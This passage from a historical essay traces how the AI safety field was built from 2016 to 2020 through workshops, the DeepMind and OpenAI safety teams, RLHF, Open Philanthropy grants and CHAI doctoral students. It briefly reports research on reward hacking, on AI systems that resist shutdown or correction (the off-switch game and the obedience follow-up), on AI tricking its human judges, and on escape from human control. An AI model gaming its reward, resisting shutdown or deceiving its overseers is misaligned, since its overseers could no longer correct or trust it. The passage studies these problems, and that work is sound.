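Most of this praise came from the authors or their friends, so Etzioni's is the most informative. But agreeing that a problem deserves attention doesn't commit a researcher to working on it. Amodei hadn't met anyone who thought nobody should work on these problems, but he had heard colleagues say the work was somebody else's job.

### What a workshop offers a researcher

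Researchers who wanted to work on the paper's problems still needed somewhere to present their results. A workshop is the easiest to supply of the things missing in Dewey's chicken-and-egg problem. It is usually a one-day meeting attached to a large conference. The organisers choose a subject, invite a few speakers and select short papers, and much of the audience is already at the conference.

The most tangible benefit of a workshop is a publication. Workshop papers generally count for less than main conference papers, but they take less work, and authors can often develop them into full papers later. A workshop can therefore justify spending a few weeks on an unfamiliar problem, though probably not a change of career. The author also gets an audience of people who know the methods and may want to collaborate. This may be the only such audience for a doctoral student whose supervisor has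 no interest in AI safety.

Respectability is harder to measure but may matter more. Bostrom's "crackpot factor" deterred academics partly because each had to guess what the others would think. Researchers who were curious about AI risk had good reason to keep quiet if they expected colleagues to laugh, and their silence made the subject look less respectable still. A workshop at a major conference helps to counter this because it is public. A student can show a sceptical supervisor that the conference has accepted the topic and that well-known professors are organising the event. The supervisor can then conclude that the student's reputation will survive, even without sharing the professors' concerns.

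A workshop lends respectability to the subject its organisers advertise. If that subject is reliability, researchers can safely say they work on it, but they may still hesitate to mention human extinction.

### The workshops on reliable machine learning, 2016–2017

Steinhardt's first workshop, "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", took place in New York on 23 June 2016, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). One of FLI's 2015 grants supported it. *CfP*, the call for papers (Steinhardt 2016), listed six organisers. Thomas Dietterich and Percy Liang were established professors who had also won FLI grants, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor came from MIRI, and Adrian Weller came from Cambridge. MIRI's staff were thus working on equal terms with leading academics at a mainstream conference, a signal that an uncertain researcher might notice.

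The call was about reliability, including how a system could cope with unfamiliar or hostile inputs and adapt when its environment changed, and how people could monitor it and intervene. The examples were self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants. Steinhardt did say the aim was to keep AI systems "robust and beneficial in the long run", which echoes FLI's open letter, but a reader who didn't know the letter would hardly have noticed. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had been good for field-building, but it did not report how many people had submitted papers or attended, and Steinhardt was one of its advisers.

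A second workshop with the same title followed on 9 December in Barcelona, at the conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS). Steinhardt, Liang and Weller organised it with Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley and David Duvenaud of Toronto, and this time none of the organisers was from MIRI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge co-sponsored it. According to CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, such workshops "embed safety in the wider field, and provide a publication venue", and this one featured 29 papers in AI safety.

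In the official NIPS abstract for *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, the organisers described the workshop differently, saying they wanted to strengthen "reliability engineering for machine learning". The panel discussed the challenges of making ML reliable in practice. Both descriptions may be accurate, because CSER used "AI safety" broadly. CSER's figure of 29 therefore doesn't show how many of the papers dealt with long-term risk. Some of the researchers who wrote them may not have known that a centre for existential risk would count them as safety researchers.

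The series returned to ICML in 2017 with *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*. The workshop invited people from reinforcement learning, game theory, cognitive science, security and other fields, and its abstract again used self-driving cars and surgical assistants as examples.

### The safety workshops of 2019

By 2019 organisers were willing to put "safety" in a workshop's title and mention the long term openly. The SafeAI workshop took place in Honolulu on 27 January, at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Its call for papers included the aim to "bridge short-term with long-term issues". The programme in CSER's *SafeAI 2019* lists keynotes by Sandeep Neema of DARPA and Francesca Rossi of IBM, and an invited talk by Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain. Goodfellow worked on adversarial examples, which are trick inputs like Dewey's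 panda. One paper was about minimising negative side effects, the first problem on the 2016 list. Another, on the safety-relevant characteristics of AI systems, had co-authors from CSER. Peter Stone, who had won an FLI grant the year before, contributed to a paper on how robots can move safely around people.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) held a workshop called "Safe Machine Learning" in spring 2019. Krakovna, one of the organisers, wrote in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) that a main goal had been to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. The organisers divided the subject into specification (defining what the system is for), robustness (making it withstand disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it). Each heading covered topics from both groups. Specification, for example, included fairness as well as reward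 hacking.

About 100 people came to the workshop. The organisers accepted 35 papers, and Krakovna classed five of them as work on long-term safety or value alignment. Of the other 30, 14 were on adversarial examples, which were already a popular topic in ML, five on interpretability, three on safe reinforcement learning, three on other kinds of robustness, two on fairness, two on verification and one on privacy. Krakovna attributed the imbalance to the submissions, since half of the near-term ones were on adversarial examples.

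Of the five long-term papers, one proposed private markets for regulating AI, and three others took up problems close to those on the 2016 list. David Krueger and colleagues studied agents with an incentive to change the conditions they face. For instance, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee might wake the owner early to make the prediction easier. Ryan Carey tested a way to stop agents exploiting a badly specified reward, and Zachary Kenton and colleagues examined how well agents avoid catastrophes in environments they haven't seen before. Researchers were evidently doing the kind of experiments Amodei and his co-authors had wanted. But at least Krueger was not a newcomer, since Amodei's team had thanked him for comments on the 2016 paper.

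The one-in-seven figure may understate how much of the workshop was relevant to long-term risk. Participants in one panel suggested that an agent that games its reward has in effect found an adversarial example for its reward function. On this view, the 14 papers on adversarial examples might also help with alignment. The panel also heard a warning that solutions to near-term problems might not be general enough to transfer. It is hard to say who was right without examining the individual papers, but even Krakovna, a sympathetic organiser, classified most of the work as near-term.

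Other workshops that year covered similar topics with no apparent connection to catastrophic risk. AAAI had one on dependable and secure ML systems the day after SafeAI, and ICML had one on uncertainty and robustness in deep learning. Much of this research would probably have grown without help from people worried about AI risk, because companies needed reliable systems for cars and hospitals.

### Whether anyone changed direction

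The most direct evidence about the paper comes from Amodei. In August 2016 he told Conn's podcast that since he joined OpenAI, a number of people had said they wanted to work on these topics, including both newcomers to ML and people who had been in the field for a while. He gave no names or numbers, and people who express interest don't always follow through. A year later, according to Wiblin's interview, OpenAI's technical safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person about to start. Amodei and Christiano had both co-written the paper, so it had not yet brought many recruits to that team.

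By then Amodei and Christiano had followed up the paper with an experiment. With another OpenAI researcher and three people at DeepMind, they trained a system to learn a goal from a person who repeatedly chose the better of two short video clips. Amodei told Wiblin that some people now understood what he meant by safety work, while others thought it was ordinary ML and couldn't see how it related to advanced AI. The second reaction was a predictable drawback of choosing problems that looked like ordinary ML.

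Citations are much easier to find. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls "Concrete Problems" a landmark, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses its list of problems and its cleaning robot example. The paper gave people a shared vocabulary. But researchers can cite it in an introduction without changing their research plans, so even a very large number of citations wouldn't show that it had recruited anyone.

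Citations are better evidence of the paper's influence on some of the five problems than on others. Amodei and colleagues described safe exploration as arguably the most studied of the five, so later papers on it may continue an existing line of research. They found much less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) cites several later studies of side effects, including one whose method penalises an agent for making parts of its environment harder to reach. One would expect this growth if *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had directed attention to a neglected problem, but the growth doesn't show whether the researchers came from elsewhere in ML or were already concerned about AI risk.

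The evidence for the workshops' influence is weaker. CSER said that the NIPS meeting had encouraged leading AI researchers to publish on AI safety, but as a sponsor it had an interest in saying so, and it gave no example of anyone who had changed research subject. Comparing what the workshop authors published before and after they took part would be a useful test, but neither CSER nor Open Philanthropy reported doing this.

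## The safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI

ML researchers could present safety research at workshops, but few people could work on it for years without being paid. DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco could offer full-time jobs, and both built safety teams between 2016 and 2018. The teams were small, and most of their founders were already interested in AI risk when they joined.

### How the teams formed

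OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory whose founders included Musk and the investor Sam Altman. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was one of its early recruits. In *Team update*, Brockman introduced him as a Berkeley PhD student who had written extensively about AI safety. Christiano had also won two awards at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, which gave him a reputation among academics who might never have read his safety work. He started as an intern. When the laboratory had 45 staff, a later notice, also titled *Team update*, listed him among seven former interns who had joined full-time.

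Amodei told Wiblin that he had joined OpenAI around July 2016. OpenAI's *Team update August* is consistent with this date, as is Altman's later tribute to Amodei's "four and a half years" there, quoted in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. Amodei said that hiring was hard, that Brockman was very good at it, and that he himself had not been much involved except on the safety side.

OpenAI's safety team grew slowly. AI Impacts credited it with at most one and a half full-time researchers at the end of 2016. In July 2017, when the laboratory had about 55 staff, Amodei and Christiano were still waiting for a third member to join them. Amodei also gave a rougher figure of three or four people doing technical safety work, presumably including the new recruit. By November he was Team Lead for Safety Research, according to TWIML's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017).

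It is less clear when DeepMind's team formed. Business Insider reported that the company had hired Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into its AI safety group, but could not find out when the group had started. The three were probably hired in 2016, since AI Impacts counted three or four full-time safety researchers at DeepMind at the end of that year, most of whom had just joined.

Krakovna had a PhD in statistics from Harvard, had worked as an engineer at Google and had co-founded FLI. Leike was a research associate at FHI. He had written his thesis on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, and later moved from theory to experiments. Ortega had a PhD in ML from Cambridge and applied ideas from information theory and statistical physics to decision-making. Of the three backgrounds as Business Insider described them, only Ortega's had no obvious connection with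 AI risk.

In March 2018 the team was still short of people with ML PhDs or equivalent experience, Leike told Wiblin and Harris in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018). By December 2019 he led one of three teams in DeepMind's technical AGI group, according to the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). All three worked on making advanced AI aligned and beneficial, so safety research at DeepMind had evidently grown a good deal since 2016.

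Four of the five founding members with known backgrounds (Amodei, Christiano, Krakovna and Leike) had written about AI risk or belonged to an organisation that worked on it. The laboratories were therefore mostly hiring people who needed no persuading. Moving a researcher from FHI to DeepMind helps the field only if the researcher gets more done there or attracts others. Tom Brown is a more plausible convert. He joined OpenAI after running the technical side of a start-up and soon worked with the safety team on an important paper. OpenAI's short profile of him mentions no earlier interest in AI risk, although staff profiles seldom explain people's motives.

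### How the teams described their work

On his website, Leike described his research problems as "orthogonal to capability", meaning separate from how powerful a system is. He wanted to know how to design or learn a good objective, how to give agents an incentive to act in people's interests, and how to avoid degenerate solutions like that of the boat that circled a lagoon collecting points.

Amodei wanted safety research to extend what ML could do. He told jefftk that an intelligent system has to make predictions, choose actions and pursue complex goals. Researchers had concentrated on predictions and actions because many problems, such as winning at Go, have goals that are easy to state. Amodei worried that if this continued, people might build AGI with little experience specifying complex goals. Better ways to specify goals would make existing systems more useful and might prevent an accident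 later.

These descriptions suggest different ways to recruit. If a problem has nothing to do with capability, a funder can be fairly sure that someone who works on it is doing safety research. But an ambitious ML researcher will probably find Amodei's kind of problem more attractive, because solving it counts as progress in ML.

Amodei also thought that his approach would sound more reasonable to outsiders. He told Wired, as quoted in Axios' *Google and Musk move to prevent AI apocalypse* (2017), that studying the fairly mundane things that go wrong in current systems seemed "less scary and a lot saner" than talking about a problem that might arise in 50 years. His team did a little strategy work too, mainly on how laboratories could cooperate with each other and with policymakers.

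DeepMind's team also studied failures in simple settings. In December 2017, Fortune (2017) reported on tests of whether learning systems would stray from safe behaviour. The researchers wanted to learn how to switch off a system that became dangerous, prevent unintended side effects, and make agents cope when conditions differed from those in training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had listed the last two problems. Amodei also mentioned that Stuart Armstrong of FHI had collaborated with DeepMind on interruptibility, the question of whether people can safely stop a learning system.

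In September 2018 the team started a blog, which Krakovna, posting as Vika (2018), announced on LessWrong in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. In the first post, Ortega and Vishal Maini divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Krakovna and her fellow organisers used the same headings for the ICLR workshop the following spring, which introduced them to researchers who had never worked at DeepMind.

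### Learning from human preferences

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* is the best early example of safety research that was also good machine learning. Christiano, Brown and Amodei of OpenAI published it in June 2017 with Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind. Legg's name on the paper meant that one of DeepMind's founders was working on safety himself.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Normally a programmer writes the formula that calculates the reward. This works for chess or Go, because a short script can check who has won. Amodei explained to Wiblin that it works badly for holding a conversation. A simple formula leaves out most of what makes a conversation good, and anyone who tries to write a complete one will probably make mistakes.

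The six researchers replaced the formula with a model of what a person wants, and trained it in a loop:

1. The agent acts, at first randomly, and a person watches two short video clips of its behaviour and picks the better one.
2. A neural network learns from these choices to predict which behaviour the person would prefer.
3. The agent tries to earn as much of this predicted reward as possible, and the person then compares clips of its new behaviour.

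The system can save the person's time by asking mainly about cases where the network is unsure.

Amodei said that the agents needed about 10 million time steps to learn some Atari games, but only a few thousand pieces of human feedback. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from a few hundred comparisons, or about half an hour of clicking, without anyone having to write a formula for a backflip.

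This result is relevant to two of the five problems in the 2016 paper. It partly remedies reward hacking, because the person can correct the agent when it finds an unwanted way to score. It also helps with scalable oversight, because the person judges only a tiny fraction of what the agent does. Amodei called it a little progress on one safety problem and warned that an AI system might trick the people judging it.

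The paper was useful for recruitment because an ML researcher could admire it without caring about catastrophic risk. Its method solved tasks that had been out of reach because nobody could specify the reward, and NIPS accepted it. People now call the general method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The Dwarkesh Podcast credits Christiano with leading its invention at OpenAI, though half of the paper's authors worked at DeepMind. Critics later debated whether the method had also sped up capabilities research.

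### What a laboratory could offer

Pay was the most obvious attraction. At AI Impacts' rough figure of $300,000 a year per researcher, a nonprofit with MIRI's budget could have afforded only a handful.

Computing power and engineers were probably just as important for the kind of research Amodei wanted to do. An experiment in which agents play Atari for millions of steps needs a lot of both. OpenAI had also built Universe, a platform meant to let agents play thousands of browser games. Amodei was excited about it because he could train an agent on one racing game and then watch how it misbehaved in another. Universe had technical problems, and by mid-2017 OpenAI was trying to replace it with something easier to use. A small nonprofit could hardly have paid to develop either platform.

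When Wiblin asked why he had joined OpenAI, Amodei mentioned the talented researchers and the chance to think about safety in the context of ongoing AI research. He said OpenAI's general view was that people have to be at the forefront of AI to work on its safety. Anyone at the forefront can also build safety measures into the final system. Researchers at a nonprofit can publish a remedy, but they have to hope that a laboratory adopts it.

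A job at a laboratory also carried less professional risk. Researchers could keep publishing at ML conferences, so they would still have a good ML record if their safety ideas failed. Amodei accepted that his own work might prove irrelevant to advanced AI, and said he would be "pretty happy" even then, since he would just have pursued a different direction in ML. Someone who had spent the same years on MIRI's mathematics would have found it harder to get an ML job afterwards.

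The drawback was that safety researchers depended on an employer whose main aim was to make AI more powerful. Amodei and Christiano made up less than 4% of OpenAI's staff in July 2017. Amodei said that most of their colleagues considered safety issues at least worth thinking about, but a team that small would have had little influence if the laboratory's priorities changed.

### Internships, residencies and fellowships

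Someone with a strong PhD in ML could apply to either laboratory for a research job. Others needed to gain experience first, and the table shows the main routes. Only an internship could be specifically for safety, if the intern joined a safety team.

| Route | Who could apply | What it offered | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internships at OpenAI and DeepMind | Mostly students, including people partway through a PhD | Research experience at the laboratory | Seven former OpenAI interns, including Christiano, had joined full-time by the time it had 45 staff |
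| Google Brain residency | People early in their careers or from other fields | A year of studying ML with Google's researchers | Several residents applied to OpenAI or elsewhere |
| OpenAI Fellows, 2018 | People with no formal background in AI who could show past projects or serious self-study | Six months, with pay similar to that of selective software internships in the San Francisco Bay Area | OpenAI hired "a number" of the first six Fellows and all of the second six |
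| OpenAI Scholars, 2018 | Members of groups under-represented in science and engineering, with permission to work in the US | Three months of study, mostly remote, with $7,500 a month and $25,000 in cloud computing credits | Eight people finished, and some joined OpenAI |

Internships had the clearest connection with safety. Amodei said that some people left a PhD after a year or two, interned at OpenAI, DeepMind or a similar place, and then got a job. OpenAI also took interns from Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where students were already working on alignment. Christiano went from an internship to a safety job, but he had already been writing about safety for years.

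The Fellows programme was for people who wanted to move into AI research from another field. *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018) said that Fellows would spend two months on a curriculum and a research proposal, then four months on the proposed project. It listed multi-agent reinforcement learning, generative models and robotics as example topics. It did not mention safety, although Schulman had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

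Hall (2018), in *OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018*, reported that all six members of the first group had written or contributed to papers. OpenAI's page about the group includes some of their projects. Sam McCandlish found a predictable trade-off between the experience and the training time an agent needs to reach a given score. Yilun Du worked on energy-based models, a kind of generative model, and reported that they performed unusually well on data unlike their training data. His result is relevant to distributional shift, another of the problems in the 2016 paper, but he presented it as an advance in generative models.

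OpenAI (2019) announced that it had hired all six members of the second group. It had given priority to applicants who could stay on full-time, which makes the result less remarkable. By the 2019 winter round, OpenAI was also asking for experience with research projects. The programme was a good way for OpenAI to find staff, and it brought in people from genetics, physics and software engineering. But most of them presumably joined the laboratory's general research, so a funder concerned with catastrophic risk would need to know how many later moved to safety before counting the programme as a success.

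The purpose of the Scholars programme, by contrast, was to make the field of AI more diverse. OpenAI (2018) hoped rather than expected that some Scholars would join its staff. Applicants had to be comfortable with Python and able to follow introductory articles on calculus and linear algebra. OpenAI also asked how the money and mentoring would help them achieve something they couldn't achieve otherwise, a counterfactual effect that safety funders found difficult to judge.

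One Scholar, Nadja Rhodes, was a software developer at Microsoft who had taught herself some deep learning. Synced's *OpenAI Scholars Initiative Promotes Diversity in AI* (2018) reports that she had applied unsuccessfully to several AI residencies before OpenAI accepted her. She may well not have moved into ML without the programme. OpenAI said that all eight members of the first group were going on to work or teach in ML, but it did not say that any were going into safety. For the 2019 group, OpenAI added a guaranteed interview for a full-time job.

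### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million, or $10 million a year for three years. It was the largest sum that a safety funder gave to DeepMind or OpenAI between 2015 and 2019, and it was not tied to hiring safety researchers. Each year's payment was larger than AI Impacts' estimate of what the entire AI safety field had spent in 2016.

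Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that OpenAI first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and press for alignment research, careful analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this role rather than from what OpenAI did with the money.

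Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence on events than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. It therefore wanted close ties with a laboratory that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Open Philanthropy also found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead, and preferred being able to react to events over betting on a particular line of research.

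Open Philanthropy also hoped that its involvement would lead to more safety research inside OpenAI, make the subject more respectable elsewhere and improve the career options of leading researchers who wanted to work on it. It expected to form relationships with top researchers that would help with its other grants.

Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers to decide which laboratories were in the lead. Two of those advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, but readers can't tell whether a funder without them would have reached the same conclusion.

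The most direct objection to the grant is that it strengthened a developer of advanced AI. It was general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art. The grant was also large for a laboratory of that size. If each of the 55 staff had cost as much as AI Impacts' figure for a typical safety researcher, OpenAI's staff costs would have been about $16.5 million a year, and the grant would have covered about 60% of that.

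In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman also objected that OpenAI and DeepMind were, more likely than not, working largely on problems with little relevance to superintelligence. If so, he argued, OpenAI would draw attention and money away from groups that worked on the problem directly, such as MIRI and FHI, by presenting its short-term research as a route to safe superintelligence. As an example, he noted that Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a larger grant than it had recently given MIRI.

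Open Philanthropy's case for the grant contains a reply to the first objection. OpenAI had substantial funding from other sources, so it would probably have kept building more powerful systems anyway. The grant gave someone who worried about the risks a seat on the board. Wiblin said OpenAI had $1 billion at its disposal, and if that money was really available, an extra $10 million a year can't have sped it up very much. Hoffman's objection is harder to answer this way, because it concerns where Open Philanthropy's money and attention would otherwise have gone.

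The grant's value therefore depends largely on what Karnofsky could achieve on the board. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities, with a full review after three years. The grant came with no hiring target, and four months after it was announced, OpenAI's safety team still had only two members.

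## The Center for Human-Compatible AI and other university groups

The laboratories wanted safety researchers with a PhD in ML or similar experience. A doctoral student spends years on a topic that a professor has agreed to supervise, so a senior professor who cares about AI safety can train safety researchers directly. The professor can also lend them credibility and hire interns who may later apply for a doctorate. Stuart Russell did all of this at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which he founded at Berkeley in 2016.

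### How the centre began

Open Philanthropy funded the launch with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, which CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) announced on 29 August. Open Philanthropy explained that it knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI as Russell. He also had a good reputation throughout the field. Academics who feared Bostrom's "crackpot factor" would have had difficulty dismissing Russell as a crackpot, since many of them taught from his textbook.

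Open Philanthropy had also noticed that successful efforts to build new research fields very often included new academic centres. It hoped the centre would make it easier for curious researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps take it up. It wanted existing safety researchers to have more time for the subject, and hoped a well-funded centre at a major university would establish their work as part of ML.

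The centre probably would not have existed without the grant. Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. But he had committed most of this or soon would, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new money. He had also applied to the NSF for $7 million to $10 million, but Open Philanthropy decided not to wait because competition for those grants was fierce and a decision was many months away.

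The grant came to about $1.1 million a year. Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year, so he still had to raise money elsewhere. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI about nine times as much per year from 2017. It was fairly cautious about the centre's prospects, estimating a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

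Open Philanthropy's later support went partly to students. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) records $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) lists a January 2021 renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, intended to expand both research and student training.

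Seven other professors joined Russell at the start. Three were at Berkeley: Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who worked on robotics, and Tom Griffiths, a psychologist. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern were at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja were at Michigan. They gave the centre more standing, but not all of them were mainly interested in AI safety. Singh's biography in CHAI's *Our People* lists his main interest as building agents that can learn to be broadly competent, which is closer to capabilities research than to safety.

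### The doctoral students

By September 2020, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) had nine faculty investigators and roughly 25 PhD students, according to the *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020). CHAI gives approximate start and end dates for 13 former doctoral students who began by 2019.

| PhD began | Students, with the year each finished |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Dorsa Sadigh (2017) |
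| 2013 | Jaime Fernández Fisac (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) |
| 2014 | Rohin Shah (2020) |
| 2015 | Thomas Krendl Gilbert (2021) |
| 2016 | Thanard Kurutach (2020), Vael Gates (2021), Michael Dennis (2023) |
| 2017 | Smitha Milli (2022), Adam Gleave (2023) |
| 2018 | Dan Hendrycks (2022), Sam Toyer (2024) |
| 2019 | Olivia Watkins (2024) |

Five of the 13 were already at Berkeley when the centre opened, but it gave them weekly seminars, courses and colleagues with similar concerns. The courses also attracted students from elsewhere in the university. Russell and Dragan taught a course on human-compatible AI in spring 2016. Fisac, then three years into a doctorate on control and robotics, attended it and began coming to the centre's seminar. Russell counted 12 of the 21 papers Fisac had written since July 2016 as directly related to the centre's goals.

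According to CHAI, Milli began even earlier, working as an undergraduate with Russell, Dragan and Hadfield-Menell on when robots should obey people. She then stayed at Berkeley for her PhD. Russell also noted that more applicants to Berkeley's AI laboratory were mentioning the centre in their statements. Some may have chosen Berkeley because of the centre, but they were already interested in AI safety when they applied.

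### Three students

Daniel Filan was probably concerned about AI risk before he started his PhD. In 2016 he worked with Marcus Hutter and two others on whether an advanced AI might rewrite its own code to give itself easier goals. They concluded that it would not if it foresaw the consequences of the change and judged them by its present goals. Russell supervised him at Berkeley, and Filan (2021) recalled that many long conversations with Hadfield-Menell, another student, in the first couple of years of his PhD had helped to shape how he viewed research on existential risk from AI. Filan would probably have worked on safety wherever he went, so the centre mainly gave him a suitable supervisor and people to talk to.

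Hadfield-Menell started out in robotics. He told Perry (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, that near the end of his first year his adviser, presumably Russell, returned from a sabbatical talking about value alignment and existential risk. Hadfield-Menell began thinking about how to give AI systems the right objectives, and about a year later this became his main research topic. He is the clearest example of a student drawn into the field by a supervisor. But his case is not evidence of what Open Philanthropy's grant to the centre achieved, because he started in 2013 and so must have changed direction around 2015, before the grant.

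His research with Russell shows what a supervisor can contribute beyond encouragement. The mathematics of AI usually takes the objective as given. With Abbeel and Dragan, they instead described a game between a person and a robot, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Both players try to achieve what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it from the person's behaviour.

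Their paper "The Off-Switch Game" used this idea to analyze when a robot would let someone turn it off. Suppose the robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 10 points or −6 points to a person. Acting straight away is worth 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. Leaving the choice to someone who knows the true value is worth 5 points on average, because that person will allow a helpful action and stop a harmful one. In general, if U is the value of the action, deferring to such a person is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average, since a blocked action counts as zero. This is never less than E[U], the average value of acting, or zero, the value of switching off.

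The robot therefore has no reason to disable its switch, as long as it is uncertain about U and the person chooses rationally. Hadfield-Menell told Perry that it was not fair to assume real people choose rationally, and that even a little irrationality could break the guarantee. In the follow-up paper on obedience, which Milli led, the researchers studied how a robot has less reason to let people overrule it as it becomes more confident that it knows what they want.

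Rohin Shah came to AI safety from program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs, on which he began a PhD under Ras Bodik in 2014. Shah says in *What's been happening in AI alignment?* that he became convinced it was important to build safe, aligned AI, and moved to the centre at the start of his fourth year. He had to change supervisors as well as topics, and ended up working with Dragan, Abbeel and Russell.

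Shah had been active in effective altruism well before this. According to his biography in the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, he was co-president of the Berkeley group in 2015–16 and ran the University of Washington group the year after. The centre therefore probably did not persuade him to care about large-scale risks, but it gave him somewhere to work on them without abandoning his PhD.

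At the centre, Shah studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out someone's goals by watching what they do. The topic was first on Open Philanthropy's list of what the centre might investigate. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (Perry, 2018), he illustrated the main difficulty with a student who procrastinates and misses a deadline. A system that assumes people are rational might conclude that students like missing deadlines. Shah wanted the system to learn people's biases as well as their goals, but a known mathematical result rules this out in general. For example, someone who picks an apple over an orange may like apples, or may like oranges and be extremely bad at getting what they want.

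Shah looked for weaker assumptions that would make the problem solvable, such as assuming that people are often close to rational. He described the results as somewhere in the middle, "maybe more on the negative side", and said he had become less optimistic about the approach. ICML accepted the paper in 2019. He had also started a weekly newsletter summarising alignment research, which had more than 1,700 subscribers by 2020.

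### Why the supervisor's interest matters

Hadfield-Menell and Shah both needed professors who would accept safety as a thesis topic. A supervisor judges whether a project is good enough for a doctorate, writes the references a student needs for an academic job, and often controls the student's pay. A student whose supervisor thinks AI safety is a waste of time can argue, but may lose their salary if they fail to persuade the supervisor. Students can change supervisors, as Shah did, but only if another professor will take them on.

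An advisor's knowledge of the field also matters. A sympathetic roboticist may allow a thesis on alignment but be unable to say which problems are important or which ideas others have already tried. Hadfield-Menell partly made up for this by remotely advising interested students at other universities. He could help them choose a problem, but he couldn't pay them or approve their theses.

Students whose supervisors had other interests could still do safety work where it overlapped with their supervisors' fields. Gates, a student of Griffiths, studied how people infer each other's beliefs and intentions, and used this to help make the robot's model of the person more realistic in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Sadigh came from Shankar Sastry's laboratory and got to know the centre through a collaboration with Dragan. This is a practical way to involve people who would never write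 a whole thesis on alignment, and it gives them skills that pure safety researchers may lack.

But it also makes relabelling harder to detect. Russell counted 33 of Sadigh's 44 papers since July 2016 as directly related to the centre's goals. One of his examples is about reducing congestion on roads that self-driving cars share with human drivers. He reasonably regarded it as an early study of interactions between many people and many AI systems, but a transport researcher could have written the same paper without any interest in catastrophic risk.

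FHI offered internships and doctoral scholarships in Oxford. It could give students a community where existential risk was a normal research topic, but it did little technical work, so an ML student with a scholarship would presumably still have needed a supervisor in another department. Michael Cohen, for instance, wrote his Oxford doctorate under Michael Osborne, and has studied when advanced AI agents might escape human control. A scholarship helps most when a willing supervisor has no money for another student. Russell, by contrast, could offer both supervision and funding. Open Philanthropy later tried to give students more independence with fellowships they could hold under any supervisor.

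### Interns and visitors

The centre also took on people who had not yet started a PhD. CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019) says that its first two groups of interns spent a semester there. Each intern had a research project and was mentored by a PhD student, who helped with the project from start to publication. This let the centre train more people than its professors could supervise and gave the PhD students practice in managing research. One intern, Matthew Rahtz, said he was leaving with "a very different view on what kind of research is valuable". He and another intern, Aaron Tucker, went to the 2018 NeurIPS conference with four of the centre's PhD students. The 2018 interns also met MIRI's interns at a weekend workshop.

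The groups were small. CHAI (2021) welcomed 16 interns and collaborators that year, its largest group up to then. The centre looked for applicants among people who already followed the subject. Filan, posting as DanielFilan (2018), advertised the programme on LessWrong in *Research internship position at CHAI*. Almost two years later, martinfukui (2019) used the same forum to invite undergraduates and graduate students to apply, and said in *CHAI Internship applications are due by 12/15* that the centre relied on word of mouth. Steven Wang, an intern who became a research engineer there, had taken an interest in AI safety after reading the 80,000 Hours career guide. The internship was therefore probably better at training people who were already concerned than at persuading anyone new.

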